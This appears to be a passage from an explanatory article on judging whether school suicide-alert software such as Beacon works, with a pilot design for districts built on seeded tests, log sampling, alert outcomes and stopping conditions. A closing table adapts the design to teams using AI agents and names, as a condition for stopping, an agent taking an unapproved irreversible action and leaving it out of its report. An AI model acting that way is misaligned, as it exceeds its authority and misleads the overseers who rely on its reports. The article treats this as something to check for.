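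Other events also affected those two years. Schools closed and reopened at different times, and the 988 crisis line opened in July 2022. Research on 988 shows how to check for such effects. According to Fortune (2026), suicides among young adults fell 11% over the line's first two and a half years, and the gap between expected and actual deaths was larger in the ten states where calls had risen most. The researchers also looked at groups that 988 should have affected less or not at all. The Miami Herald reports that the fall was only 4.5% among people over 65, who use the line less, and that there was none among young people in England. Young adults' deaths from cancer didn't change either, so the fall in suicides wasn't just part of a general improvement in their health.

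Similar checks could test the Beacon result. If suicides among adults over 30 were also 26% lower in the Beacon counties, the software could hardly be the reason. It would also count against the software's effect if the gap among young people were just as large in summer, when many pupils don't use school devices. Researchers could also choose control counties that resemble the Beacon counties more closely. An earlier evaluation of a national youth suicide prevention program matched 466 participating counties with 1,161 nonparticipating counties on their characteristics before the program began (summarized in NEJM Journal Watch).

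Schools also need to know how many alerts were false, how many pupils the police visited and how many stopped asking for help, which even a perfect comparison of county death rates wouldn't show. The data end in 2022, and GoGuardian added monitoring of AI chats only in the summer of 2025, so the study isn't evidence about reports on conversations with AI.

The company has also counted alerts as cases of harm prevented. In a September 2025 press release, it said that Beacon "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm". According to a footnote, this is the number of at-risk students whom Beacon's alerts brought to schools' attention. The claim is true only if every alert was correct, every one of these students would otherwise have come to harm, and every school's response worked.

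A randomized trial would settle the question, but it would need millions of pupils. If 10 in every 100,000 pupils die by suicide each year and the software prevents a quarter of those deaths, a year-long trial would need about 2.2 million pupils with the software and 2.2 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At that rate, a district of 10,000 pupils would average one suicide a year without the software, so having none or two in the year after buying it is almost no evidence of whether it works.

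### A pilot for a school

A single district can still learn a lot by measuring things that happen more often than deaths. Suppose the hypothetical district of 10,000 pupils tries alerts for one school year. The American Academy of Pediatrics passes on advice to consult pupils, families and staff before adopting such software, and suggests that schools consider letting families opt out. Before the trial starts, the district should also write down what would make it stop using the alerts, because by spring staff will be used to the software and the company will be asking about renewal.

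**Seeded cases** are prepared messages that adults type on test accounts throughout the year, including at 1 a.m. and on holidays. Some describe an emergency, some are ambiguous and some are harmless, such as an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. Staff know that some alerts will be tests but not which ones. A supervisor who has the list of tests calls off the response before anyone phones a parent or the police. This tests detection, alert delivery and the response plan together. The accounts should differ in user age, history and how long they have existed, so that the district doesn't end up with 60 observations of one account. Prepared messages will probably be clearer than what frightened teenagers write, so the real detection rate is likely to be lower than the rate in these tests.

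**Logs that produced no alert.** In the example, the detector misses two pupils in need each month, among 9,882 pupils it doesn't flag. A reviewer who read the logs of 300 of these pupils, chosen at random, would have only a 6% chance of finding at least one of the two. Finding nobody wouldn't be very reassuring, because that result would also be consistent with nearly 100 missed pupils.

Checking logs just below the threshold is more productive. In the example, 400 pupils fall between the low and middle thresholds, and one of them needs help. Reading a random quarter of those logs each month would find one missed pupil about every four months. But these are still private messages, and most of the pupils have done nothing to attract attention. Pupils should know about the checks in advance, and the reviewer should see the logs without names. A second person should be able to restore a name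 if the reviewer finds someone in danger.

The other missed pupil has a low score and would almost never turn up this way. For cases like that, whenever staff learn from a friend, a parent or a hospital that a pupil was in serious trouble, they can check whether the system had sent an alert. If it had done so for 14 of 20 such pupils, it caught 70% of the cases that staff know about. This check costs very little and exposes few new messages to staff. The district should count separately any of the other six who never wrote anything on a monitored account, because no change of threshold would have helped them.

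**Staff should record an outcome for every alert.** The records in the one-page response plan already show whether the police got involved and whether each concern was real, which gives the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that were real concerns). A month later, someone checks whether the pupil got help and whether the alert led to punishment or revealed a secret. To measure delays, staff also record when the pupil wrote the message and when someone opened the alert. The district should report how many alerts met the deadline and how long the slowest took, because an average can be misleading. If staff open nine alerts two minutes after the message and a tenth after three days, the average delay is about seven hours.

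**Complaints from pupils.** Pupils need a way to complain that doesn't go through the people who receive the alerts. Few will use it, and a lack of complaints may only mean that pupils don't trust it. The district can learn more by surveying all pupils anonymously before the pilot and again near the end, asking whether they would look up something private on a school device or go to a counselor with a problem. If the district randomly chooses half of its schools to start in September and starts the rest in January, it can compare the two groups during the fall.

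**Conditions for stopping.** The numbers here are judgments, and another district could reasonably choose different ones:

- If pupils' messages leak, or an alert reaches someone whom the pupil had described as a threat, all alerts stop until the district has found and fixed the cause.
- If the system misses three of the first 20 seeded messages that state an immediate intention, the district tells families not to rely on it and pauses the pilot. A system that misses 2% of such messages would almost never fail this test, and one that misses 30% almost always would.
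- If fewer than one in five of the first 100 alerts were about something real, the district raises the threshold or adds a reviewer. The unreviewed detector in the example would probably fail this test in its first month, and the reviewed one would pass.
- If the police visit a pupil who was in no immediate danger, the district stops passing alerts to them until it has changed the response plan.
- If clearly fewer pupils say they would ask for help than before the pilot, the district ends it.

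If the district switches off the alerts, it may miss a pupil in trouble whom the system would have caught. Before switching them off, the district should tell pupils and families the date and remind them how to reach a counselor or 988.

### The same pilot for a family product or a team

| | Family product | Team that uses AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded cases | Company staff use test accounts of different ages, with different histories and times since linking | The agent works in a copy of the company's systems that contains planted problems, such as a hotel above the spending limit |
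| Logs that produced no alert | Trained reviewers read a sample from families who agreed to it | A colleague compares some uneventful reports with the full traces |
| Outcome of each alert | Parent and teenager answer a few questions separately, a week later | The manager records whether the alert changed a decision and how long it took to deal with |
| Complaints | A form that the teenager can send without the parent seeing it | A contact for employees, customers and anyone else the agent affected |
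| Conditions for stopping | Alerts go to the wrong adult, or explicit test messages produce none | The agent takes an irreversible action that nobody approved and the report leaves it out |

A family can't run most of these tests alone, and no parent should ask a child to type something suicidal to see what happens. A company could offer a button that sends a sample alert, so that parents can check that alerts reach the right phone and make a noise at night. This wouldn't test whether the software recognizes a real emergency. Parents depend on the company to test that and publish the results, including how many different accounts it tested and how long the slowest alert took.
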